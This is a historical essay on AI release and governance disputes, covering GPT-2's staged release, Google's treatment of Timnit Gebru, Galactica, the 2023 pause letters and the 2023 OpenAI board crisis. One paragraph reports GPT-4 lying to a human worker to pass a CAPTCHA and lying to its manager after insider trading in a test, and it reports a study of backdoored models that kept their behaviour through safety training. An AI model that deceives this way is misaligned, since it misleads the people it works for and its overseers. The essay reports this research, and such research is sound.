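The API also made commercial sense. Shevlane traces it to an internal tool from early 2020, which staff soon saw could become a product. Microsoft had invested $1 billion the year before, and OpenAI wanted to show that it could earn money. Other companies already sold AI this way. OpenAI might well have built a paid interface even if nobody had complained about GPT-2, and Shevlane avoids claiming that its executives saw the API mainly as a safety measure. The earlier dispute probably influenced how OpenAI policed the service more than whether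 it sold one.

The API also lasted longer than staged release because GPT-3 was much harder to copy. It had 175 billion parameters and took more than 100 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Leahy now wanted an open version, so that researchers with little money could study such models before more dangerous ones arrived. He helped lead EleutherAI, a volunteer group that tried to build one. Google could not spare enough computing power this time. A cloud company offered to supply it, but a global chip shortage delayed the hardware. By February 2022 the group's largest model had 20 billion parameters. The first freely downloadable model of GPT-3's size, BLOOM, came out that July.

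Interest in GPT-3 surged after API customers began posting demonstrations, including working computer code, in July 2020. If OpenAI wanted the model to escape notice, the API worked against that aim. Leahy told Shevlane that by proving how much size alone could achieve, OpenAI had done possibly "one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". Several of OpenAI's safety researchers left at the end of the year to found Anthropic.

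A company can control access to a model through an interface only while the weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### The argument over GPT-2 in 2025

GPT-2 soon looked harmless. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of its class for about $20 and download much larger ones for free. Looking back on the decision that year, Clark, by then at Anthropic, compared forecasting AI risks to trading shares, because in both you can be right about what will happen and still get the timing badly wrong.

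OpenAI went further in a March 2025 post about its approach to safety. The company suggested that the caution had been excessive and attributed it to a belief that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would arrive in one sudden leap. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat current systems as more dangerous than they seemed. OpenAI now expected gradual progress, and favoured releasing models and learning from how people used them.

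Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, just as it now recommended, and that none of this caution had depended on assuming a sudden leap. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes his main worry, that OpenAI's post set up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before slowing down.

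Shevlane's interviews are useful evidence because they predate the quarrel by more than three years, and they mostly support Brundage. Cameron spoke of rapid, continuing progress and of fake news around elections, and did not justify the GPT-2 decision by predicting a sudden jump to AGI. But OpenAI's later account had some basis. Staff had seen GPT-2 partly as practice for more dangerous models, and Shlegeris had persuaded Leahy with that argument alone.

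It is also hard to say what would count as a mistake. The delay set back researchers' access to the model by some months. The model did little visible damage, but nobody knows whether an immediate release would have done more. OpenAI did sometimes learn unexpected things from staged release. When it released CLIP, a model for matching images to captions, in stages in 2021, it learned that people were using the model to steer image generators, a use it had barely considered.

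### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

AI companies can withhold awkward papers as well as risky models. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on racial bias in facial recognition, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and Mitchell wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper argued that ever larger language models used a great deal of energy and learned prejudices from collections of text too big for anyone to examine properly. It also argued that the models strung words together by probability, like parrots, and that people would mistake the result for understanding.

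Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She set conditions for doing so, including an explanation of who had objected and why, and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. On December 2, Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had been fired. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper did not meet the company's standard and ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Many onlookers suspected that Google was protecting a technology it planned to sell. About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 other people signed a protest letter.

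The protest did not get Gebru her job back. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that her departure had made staff doubt their place at Google, and in February 2021 the company promised clearer rules for reviewing research and more care over sensitive departures. That month it also put its responsible AI teams under a new executive and fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Samy Bengio, a senior research manager who had supported Gebru, resigned in April. Gebru founded an independent institute at the end of the year, and some of her former team joined her.

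Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics" earlier that year and asked some authors to "strike a positive tone". A company that edits its researchers' conclusions gives outsiders good reason to distrust what it publishes about its own models. But Shevlane thinks internal review also helps explain why industrial labs withheld risky models more readily than universities, which have little power to stop a researcher from publishing. Safety advocates who want companies to control dangerous research are asking them to use much the same power that Google used against Gebru.

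The dispute drew more attention to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which came out at an academic conference in March 2021. "Stochastic parrot" became a common phrase, and Google went on building large language models.

### Galactica

Meta faced the opposite complaint, that it had released a model too readily. On November 15, 2022, it released an online demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on millions of scientific papers and reference works, and promoted it as a tool that could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Users quickly got it to produce authoritative-sounding articles on the history of bears in space and the benefits of eating crushed glass. Scientists complained that it invented references and attributed them to real researchers.

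Meta withdrew the demonstration on November 17, the third day. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was annoyed and remarked that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing it. The critics had no leverage except ridicule, but they got a large company to act in 48 hours. However, Meta left the model itself available for download, so people could still use it to produce fake science in bulk.

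OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. It made up facts and references as well, and the public loved it.

### Did criticism hold back the cautious?

After these events, some people in the industry argued that critics had made Google and Meta timid and so had left the field to a company with less to lose. LeCun said in January 2023 that both firms would suffer more than a start-up if they released systems that made things up. Dean had told Google's staff much the same in December 2022, when they asked whether the company had missed an opportunity.

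There is good evidence that fear of bad publicity slowed some releases. Google built a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters in January 2020 but withheld it, citing safety and bias. Microsoft withheld a 17-billion-parameter model the next month. Cameron told Shevlane that Microsoft had worried about the risks of generated text and Nvidia about its public image. Cameron believed that OpenAI had changed the incentives by making "a loud enough noise" about misuse, but had a stake in believing this, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers who had built the withheld models. Google also had a commercial reason to withhold its chatbot, because one that answered questions directly might draw users away from search and reduce its advertising revenue.

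Google held back its chatbot nearly a year before it pushed Gebru out, which doesn't fit the idea that the ethics researchers were to blame. Her paper gave a reason for caution, and Google's managers tried to suppress it.

OpenAI had also been cautious in some ways. It had started the argument about withholding models, and it kept ChatGPT's weights private and trained the model to refuse some harmful requests. Meta, supposedly held back by excessive caution, had published Galactica's weights. In February 2023 it offered a new model, LLaMA, to approved researchers, and the weights leaked within about a week. In July it made the next version free for almost anyone to download, a policy that later drew protesters to its offices.

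The claim is more persuasive about Google. Google had held back because it believed an unreliable chatbot would embarrass the company, but ChatGPT's release showed that the public would forgive many errors. Less than ten weeks later, on February 6, 2023, Google announced a rival, Bard.

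## Public letters calling for a pause or a ban, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, five weeks after Google announced Bard. Microsoft had added an early version of GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "a race starts today". At the end of March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking the competitors to stop for six months. The institute's founders included Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. Elon Musk had given it $10 million in 2015.

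### What the 2023 letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The demand was narrower than many headlines suggested. The institute explained a few days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that it did not extend to other AI research or to products already on the market.

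The labs were to spend the pause working with independent experts to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulators, track large stocks of computing power, mark synthetic media, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research.

That was a lot to do in six months. New regulators usually take years to establish, and nobody had a method that came close to proving a large language model safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The institute set no conditions for ending the pause. OpenAI had also not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power behind it, so rivals could not be sure whether the pause would cover their next models.

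More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by March 29, according to Fortune (2023). They included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. Bengio's institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. At first the website did not verify names, and pranksters signed for Xi Jinping and for Meta's Yann LeCun, who opposed the letter. *Why They're Worried*, by the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023), reported over 50,000 signatures within two months, but the letter's page on the Future of Life Institute website showed 31,810 in August 2026. The institute may have removed names it could not confirm.

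Few of the signatories had any power over a training run. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven could withhold work that their employer needed, but most of the prominent signatories of the pause letter were professors or executives of other companies. Akhil (2023), writing in that week's *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, recalled the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition of 1945. In both, scientists who had helped to build the atomic bomb objected to its use on Japan without warning, and they also failed.

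### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec wanted to know whether the signatories agreed with what they had signed. They emailed 143 early signatories, choosing the first hundred with public addresses and nearly everyone from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The study was coursework, and they warned that the sample was tiny and self-selected.

Almost none of the signatories interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and an anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when it was clear that no company would pause, so some people may have remembered being more sceptical than they were.

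These signatories mainly wanted attention, though from different audiences. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down a little, but admitted nobody could know. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to reach governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was willing to do a lot to persuade even one more person to take the risks seriously.

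Koppel feared extinction, and argued that even a 1 percent chance of it was enough reason not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4. A large majority of respondents did not expect an apocalypse and were more worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few firms. Winfield was angry about the low pay and poor psychological care of the workers who moderate online content. But every respondent thought AI was moving too fast, and none would leave it entirely to the free market.

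At least one of the letter's promoters also wanted it to create "common knowledge" that many people feared whatever came after GPT-4, according to that person's comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's LessWrong post *On the FLI Open Letter*. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Researchers who are privately worried may keep quiet until they see that their colleagues are worried too, and a long public list of signatories can lead them to speak up even if nobody grants the letter's request.

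### Objections from several sides

Sam Altman told an audience at MIT in April that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had already suspected this in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. He expected the pause to have very little effect on the pace of progress, and valued the proposal almost entirely as a symbol and a precedent. If Altman was right about GPT-5, OpenAI could have accepted the six-month pause with little disruption to its plans. But it would also have had to accept outside verification and the principle that others could tell it when to stop.

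Google's Sundar Pichai said the concerns deserved consideration but that he could not see how to carry out a pause without government involvement. LeCun and Andrew Ng, a former head of Google's deep learning team, held an online discussion in April to oppose the letter. They wanted governments to regulate products but not research.

The AI ethics researchers were angrier. The letter's first reference was to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", whose listed authors, among them Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply on March 31. They accused the institute of spreading fear and hype about imaginary digital minds when companies were already exploiting workers, flooding the world with synthetic text and concentrating power. They wanted laws forcing companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their systems produced. Two Princeton computer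 scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued that for each speculative danger in the letter there was a real one it neglected. For instance, the institute asked whether machines would take all the jobs, while AI companies were already using artists' work without paying for it.

Part of this criticism was unfair. The institute had asked about propaganda and lost jobs before loss of control, and its proposed policies included liability and watermarking, which the ethics researchers also supported. The interviews suggest that many signatories had much the same worries as the critics. But the institute asked companies to stop only the training of larger models, and delaying a successor to GPT-4 by six months would not have helped workers such as content moderators in Nairobi.

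Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed a pause because he thought it would "simply benefit China". Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, developed the argument that September in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. She expected a pause to push research towards countries outside it and to slow alignment research, which depends on experiments with the best models. A commenter who favoured a moratorium objected that she had assumed, without argument, that international control was impossible. Another commenter asked how likely such control was when the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and Israel all spoke of AI as a strategic technology they must have.

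The institute had specified that a pause should include all the key actors, so a halt by American companies alone would not have met its terms, but it offered no plan for bringing in China. A six-month pause carried only a modest risk of losing the lead to China, since the strongest models came from American and British labs and the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China the previous October. The risk would have been much greater over several years. A pause short enough to be safe from competitors was therefore probably too short to accomplish what the letter's supporters wanted.

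Some people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the institute had asked for far too little. Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter and called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to enforce the ban by bombing rogue data centres. A reporter raised his article at a White House briefing the next day and drew laughter. PauseAI, a protest group founded that spring, later demonstrated outside the companies' offices to demand a pause.

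### One sentence about extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence, 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. This was a far more frightening claim than anything most signatories of the pause letter believed, but the heads of the three companies that letter most directly concerned, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, all signed it. Bengio also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month so that he could speak freely about the risks.

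AI company executives could sign the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk because it did not commit them to anything. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, had deliberately left out policies so that people who disagreed about remedies could sign together. Less than a week before the statement was published, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then before the European Parliament, though he withdrew the remark within days. Signing the statement did not make it harder for a chief executive who sincerely feared extinction to fight a particular regulation.

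Ethics researchers suspected the executives who signed the statement of advertising the power of their products or steering lawmakers towards remote dangers. Those motives may explain some of the signatures, but not those of Hinton and Bengio, who had no such products to sell. The statement made it harder to call the fear of extinction a fringe view, and campaigners asking for more specific measures have since been able to quote the companies' own leaders.

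### What the letters changed

No frontier company paused. On May 10 Google announced that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, even though the letter had asked for a six-month pause on such training. Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada on March 9, about three weeks before the letter came out, and introduced it to the public in July. He may have wanted a pause that bound everybody, but a pause at GPT-4's level would also have given a newcomer time to catch up. When Amodei called for slower development in 2026, Musk replied "Dario is right", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026).

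Governments were more active. The White House summoned company leaders on May 4, 2023, and a Senate subcommittee questioned Altman on May 16. On July 21, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House on security testing and marking AI-generated content. Britain held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Anthropic had published the first safety framework in September, and OpenAI released its own in December.

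ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have led to some of this without any letter. Tens of millions of people had used a chatbot by March 2023, and politicians could try one themselves. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and member states had already added general-purpose AI to their draft in December 2022. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on March 31, two days after the letter became news, but it acted under privacy law. The Senate would very likely have questioned Altman that spring anyway.

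The letters' influence is easier to trace in a few cases. On April 17 a dozen members of the European Parliament, including the two leading the work on the AI Act, published a response to the pause letter. They found parts of it alarmist but shared its central concern, promised rules for powerful general-purpose models and called for a world summit. When asked about the pause at the Senate hearing, Altman argued that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed delay. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted the extinction statement in a speech a week before the Bletchley summit. These people might have acted anyway, but the letters affected what they talked about and probably moved loss of control up the agenda.

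The connection to the safety frameworks is less certain. A framework that sets conditions for halting development amounts to a conditional pause, which was easier for companies to accept than an immediate one. The campaign for a pause may have made conditional pauses look like the moderate choice, as the theory of radical flanks would predict. But the evaluators who developed the idea were testing GPT-4 before the letter appeared.

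Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, supported frameworks that autumn but did not think they were enough. In *We're Not Ready*, he put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10 percent and doubted that the world could be adequately protected by then. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. Since it was not, he was less sure about a partial pause, and he thought people with very different estimates of the danger could agree on frameworks.

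Some safety advocates came to regret the letter. In 2026 Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called it a mistake and an example of overreach, and said he had thought so publicly at the time. He also thought that most of those who warned about AI had been "extraordinarily restrained". A public deadline that passes without a disaster gives opponents an easy criticism. But the letter was popular with the public. In a YouGov poll in early April 2023, 69 percent of American adults supported a six-month pause. The institute had no way to penalize a company or government for ignoring the public.

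### The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence

In October 2023 the institute and Encode Justice, a youth group, published another letter, which asked the United States to license advanced AI. In February 2024 the institute wrote an appeal to world leaders with the Elders, a group of former statesmen. It covered the climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and drew 2,672 signatures.

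The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done "safely and controllably", and strong public support. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, which several companies had named as their goal. By August 2026 the Future of Life Institute had counted 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as on the pause letter.

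The signatories were also more varied. They included Bengio, Hinton, Wozniak, Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The institute had clearly learned from 2023. It kept the text to a sentence, as the Center for AI Safety had done, but included a demand. It named no model and set no deadline, so nobody could say after six months that the demand had expired. The requirement for public support gave people outside the field a reason to sign.

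The new demand was much more radical than the old one, because a ban that lasts until scientists agree might last for decades. It was also harder to apply. A company can tell whether it is training a large model, but it may not know until training ends whether the model will be superintelligent, and the statement did not specify who would decide. Altman, Amodei and Musk did not sign. Meta continued the work of Superintelligence Labs, a division it had opened four months earlier.

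### Whether a pause in 2023 made sense

By June 2026 Anthropic was arguing that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), a sceptical commentary, traced this position to the same fear of losing control that had inspired the 2023 letter. But Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a September essay calling for slower progress, that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, and he compared trying to solve their alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

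Amodei had already told an interviewer in October 2023 that stopping for a fixed period made little sense to him. It isn't clear which position his commercial interests favored. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. In 2023 it was behind OpenAI, so a limit at the level of GPT-4 would have let it catch up. But TechCrunch reported that April that Anthropic was trying to raise billions of dollars to build a model ten times more capable than any then available, and a longer pause would have ruined that plan.

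His argument is partly right about technical research. Researchers have learned a great deal from models that can work alone for hours, and they could not have run those experiments on GPT-4. But the models of 2023 were more useful to study than the comparison with bacteria suggests. When outside testers asked GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, it told a human worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the test for it. In November 2023 Apollo Research put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated investment portfolio, where it traded on inside information and then lied to its manager about why. People had set up both situations, and neither model could have done much harm. In January 2024 Anthropic's own researchers published a study in which they trained models of about that generation to behave badly on a hidden cue. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

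The letter also contained an answer to Amodei's question. The institute wanted the time for audits, regulators and common safety standards, and governments can hire inspectors without a more capable model. Amodei's own plan for 2026 starts with outside evaluators working inside the companies, followed by common standards, which he expects will need government support. Officials and companies could have started on both in 2023. Amodei could fairly reply that they did not need a pause to do so, and that the first frameworks and the British government's testing institute appeared that year while training continued. It is unclear whether a pause would have made them work faster, since it might also have made the matter seem less urgent.

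The deeper disagreement is over how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. If so, it makes sense to save the delay for when researchers would learn the most from it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. A six-month pause in 2023 would have been a small part of that, but such negotiations are slow, and three more years for them would have been valuable.

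## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

OpenAI's board of directors had legal control of the company, whereas the people who signed the letters of 2023 could only ask it to slow down. On November 17, 2023, four directors used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

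### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit lab whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they set up a company that could take investors' money but was controlled by the nonprofit's board.

OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times their investment, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also repeated the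 Charter's promise to merge with a like-minded organisation if that would avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise.

On paper, the directors could block a product or dismiss the chief executive even if investors lost everything. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Fletcher School. But the outside directors got most of their information about OpenAI from the chief executive they were supposed to oversee.

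### The split that produced Anthropic

Some of OpenAI's leaders lost confidence in the arrangement early. Dario Amodei, who ran research, and his sister Daniela left at the end of 2020, and in 2021 they and five other former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic. Rocket Drew of The Information attributes their departure to disagreements over how to run an AI start-up, given the speed of progress and the risks.

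Trust and power were also factors. The magazine China Entrepreneur (2026), summarising Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, reports that some of Amodei's team thought Microsoft had obtained more access to OpenAI's technology in 2019 than Altman had told them. In a 2025 deposition, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, recalled that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have its president, Greg Brockman, fired, and that Altman would neither accept nor refuse these demands. Sutskever said he did not know Amodei's exact conditions.

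Anthropic's founders wanted a more careful lab, but they believed they had to build powerful models to study them, so they became OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic held back its first chatbot, Claude, in 2022, partly to avoid speeding up a race. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had raised the commercial cost of waiting. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the competition at the time "a race to the bottom", though she blamed large companies' wish to stay dominant. The founders' departure from OpenAI also removed many of the people most likely to challenge Altman from inside, whose support could have helped the board in 2023.

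### Five days in November

By the autumn of 2023, departures had reduced the board to six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever had wanted Altman removed for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until the departures left a majority that was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

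In October 2023, the independent directors heard serious complaints about Altman from Sutskever and from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo that relied heavily on Murati's screenshots. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak.

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. OpenAI's announcement (2023) gave only one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and said this had hindered the board's work. The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but expected him to stay at the company. Brockman resigned the same day, and three others followed, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, as SiliconANGLE's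 *AI coup* (2023) reported.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that letting this happen would betray its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Murati began working to bring Altman back, and on Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

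Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft, which also offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. On Monday, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 of about 770 signed it, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report. OpenAI later said that over 95 percent had signed. Murati's name came first. Sutskever, who had told Altman of his dismissal three days earlier, also signed. He testified in 2026 that he signed to try to save OpenAI.

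The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI was about to let them sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead after a mass resignation.

Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman regained his board seat. D'Angelo stayed on as a director, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. The new directors commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. When the review ended in March 2024, Altman rejoined the board along with three new members. The loss of his seat, the only penalty against him that the deal had left in place, had lasted less than four months.

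### What the directors knew

Toner gave her fullest public explanation on a podcast in May 2024. In the transcript published with Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she accused Altman of withholding information for years and sometimes lying outright. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. According to Toner, after she co-wrote a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic than to OpenAI, he lied to other directors to get her removed.

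The first two examples are weaker than they sound. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* points out that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to developers since March 2022, and that hardly anyone at OpenAI expected much of the launch. In an office betting pool, the highest guess for the first week was 100,000 users. OpenAI said that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to set it up, and that he had no personal investment in it.

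The claim about safety processes is more serious, but Toner gave no details in 2024. One emerged in May 2026, when Murati testified at the trial of Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that he had not been telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo. In his deposition he conceded that Murati was his only source and that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review after all. Both accounts therefore depend on Murati. She is a fairly credible witness, since she testified under oath about her own conversation and had helped to restore Altman in 2023, although she now runs a rival company.

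Murati also testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026). By the end of the trial, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all accused him under oath of lying or misleading people, according to The Mendocino Voice. Altman told the jury he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

The board had also missed things it could have found out for itself. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, the entrepreneur Nathan Labenz describes spending two months in 2022 testing an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI. It would help with almost any request, and when he posed as an anti-AI radical, it proposed assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. Labenz supported releasing GPT-4 but did not think OpenAI had it under control, and staff would not tell him what conditions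 it had to meet before release.

Labenz took his concerns to a member of the board. She had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, although OpenAI had given customers access more than two months earlier. OpenAI then dropped Labenz from the testing group for talking to outsiders and told her he could not be trusted. She thanked him and said she would pursue the matter internally. Labenz blames her for not trying the model and Altman for not making clear how much attention it needed. His account also shows how easily managers could discredit a source who bypassed them.

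### Whether safety was the motive

WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents, interviewed dozens of people, and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. It found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. Many people had assumed at first that the directors had discovered a dangerous breakthrough, but Shear denied within days that the board had removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

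Toner and McCauley describe the motive differently. In an article for The Economist in May 2024, they wrote that Altman's behaviour had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". This is consistent with the review's finding about products, because the directors did not claim that a particular model was about to hurt anyone. Safety was why Altman's honesty mattered so much to them, in the sense that they had to stop the company if it ever became dangerous, and they had concluded that they could not believe him when they would depend on him to tell them.

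Sutskever's reasons were more mixed. Much of his memo concerned how Altman managed his executives, including a complaint that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. That is a reasonable grievance, but it isn't specific to safety, since many companies without a special safety mission have chief executives who do the same.

The review has limits as evidence. WilmerHale reported to Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. A finding against him would have reopened the crisis. OpenAI published only a summary. The reviewers concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether the directors were wrong to remove him. They found that the board had acted within its authority and that its brief public statement was accurate.

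Accounts also conflict about a proposed merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that the board held a call with the Amodeis that weekend about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner accepted that the call took place but said she had not arranged it and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support. OpenAI had promised to consider a merger to avoid a race, but putting its rival in charge that weekend would have confirmed the staff's worst suspicions about the board.

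### Why legal authority was not enough

The directors told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. They were probably right, but secrecy also kept them from preparing Microsoft, the senior staff or the public. WilmerHale found that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

The board then failed to explain its decision. Publishing the memo might have exposed Murati, who was now running the company, because it consisted largely of her screenshots. The board had also done little to check the memo. Sutskever had suggested several colleagues it could speak to, but he knew of no effort to do so. He later said that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. With no explanation from the board, Altman's supporters presented the situation as a choice between his return and the end of OpenAI.

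Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. Toner thinks some of them signed the letter to protect their jobs, their colleagues or the share sale, and others because they had seen Altman retaliate against critics and feared he would win. The letter shows that very few employees were willing to risk their careers by siding with four directors who would not tell them what Altman had done. Since people may sign out of fear or for money, it is poor evidence that nearly everyone admired him.

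Murati might have changed that. She had supplied much of the evidence and held Altman's job for two days. Toner testified that Murati had been watching to see which side would prevail, without realising that she would decide it. Murati described her role differently, telling a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly to bring Altman back.

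The board's biggest problem was that it controlled a legal entity whose most valuable assets could leave. Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, and it was now offering to hire OpenAI's employees. Those employees threatened to resign, as Google employees had done in 2018 to get their company out of military work, but they used the threat against the directors who were supposed to restrain the company.

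This helps explain Toner's remark about destroying OpenAI, and why the argument behind it was weak. If closing the company would have stopped dangerous research, a board with a duty to humanity might have had to consider it. But after Microsoft's offer, the same researchers would have continued the same work at a company with no Charter and no nonprofit above it. By holding out, the directors would have lost the control over that work that they were trying to keep.

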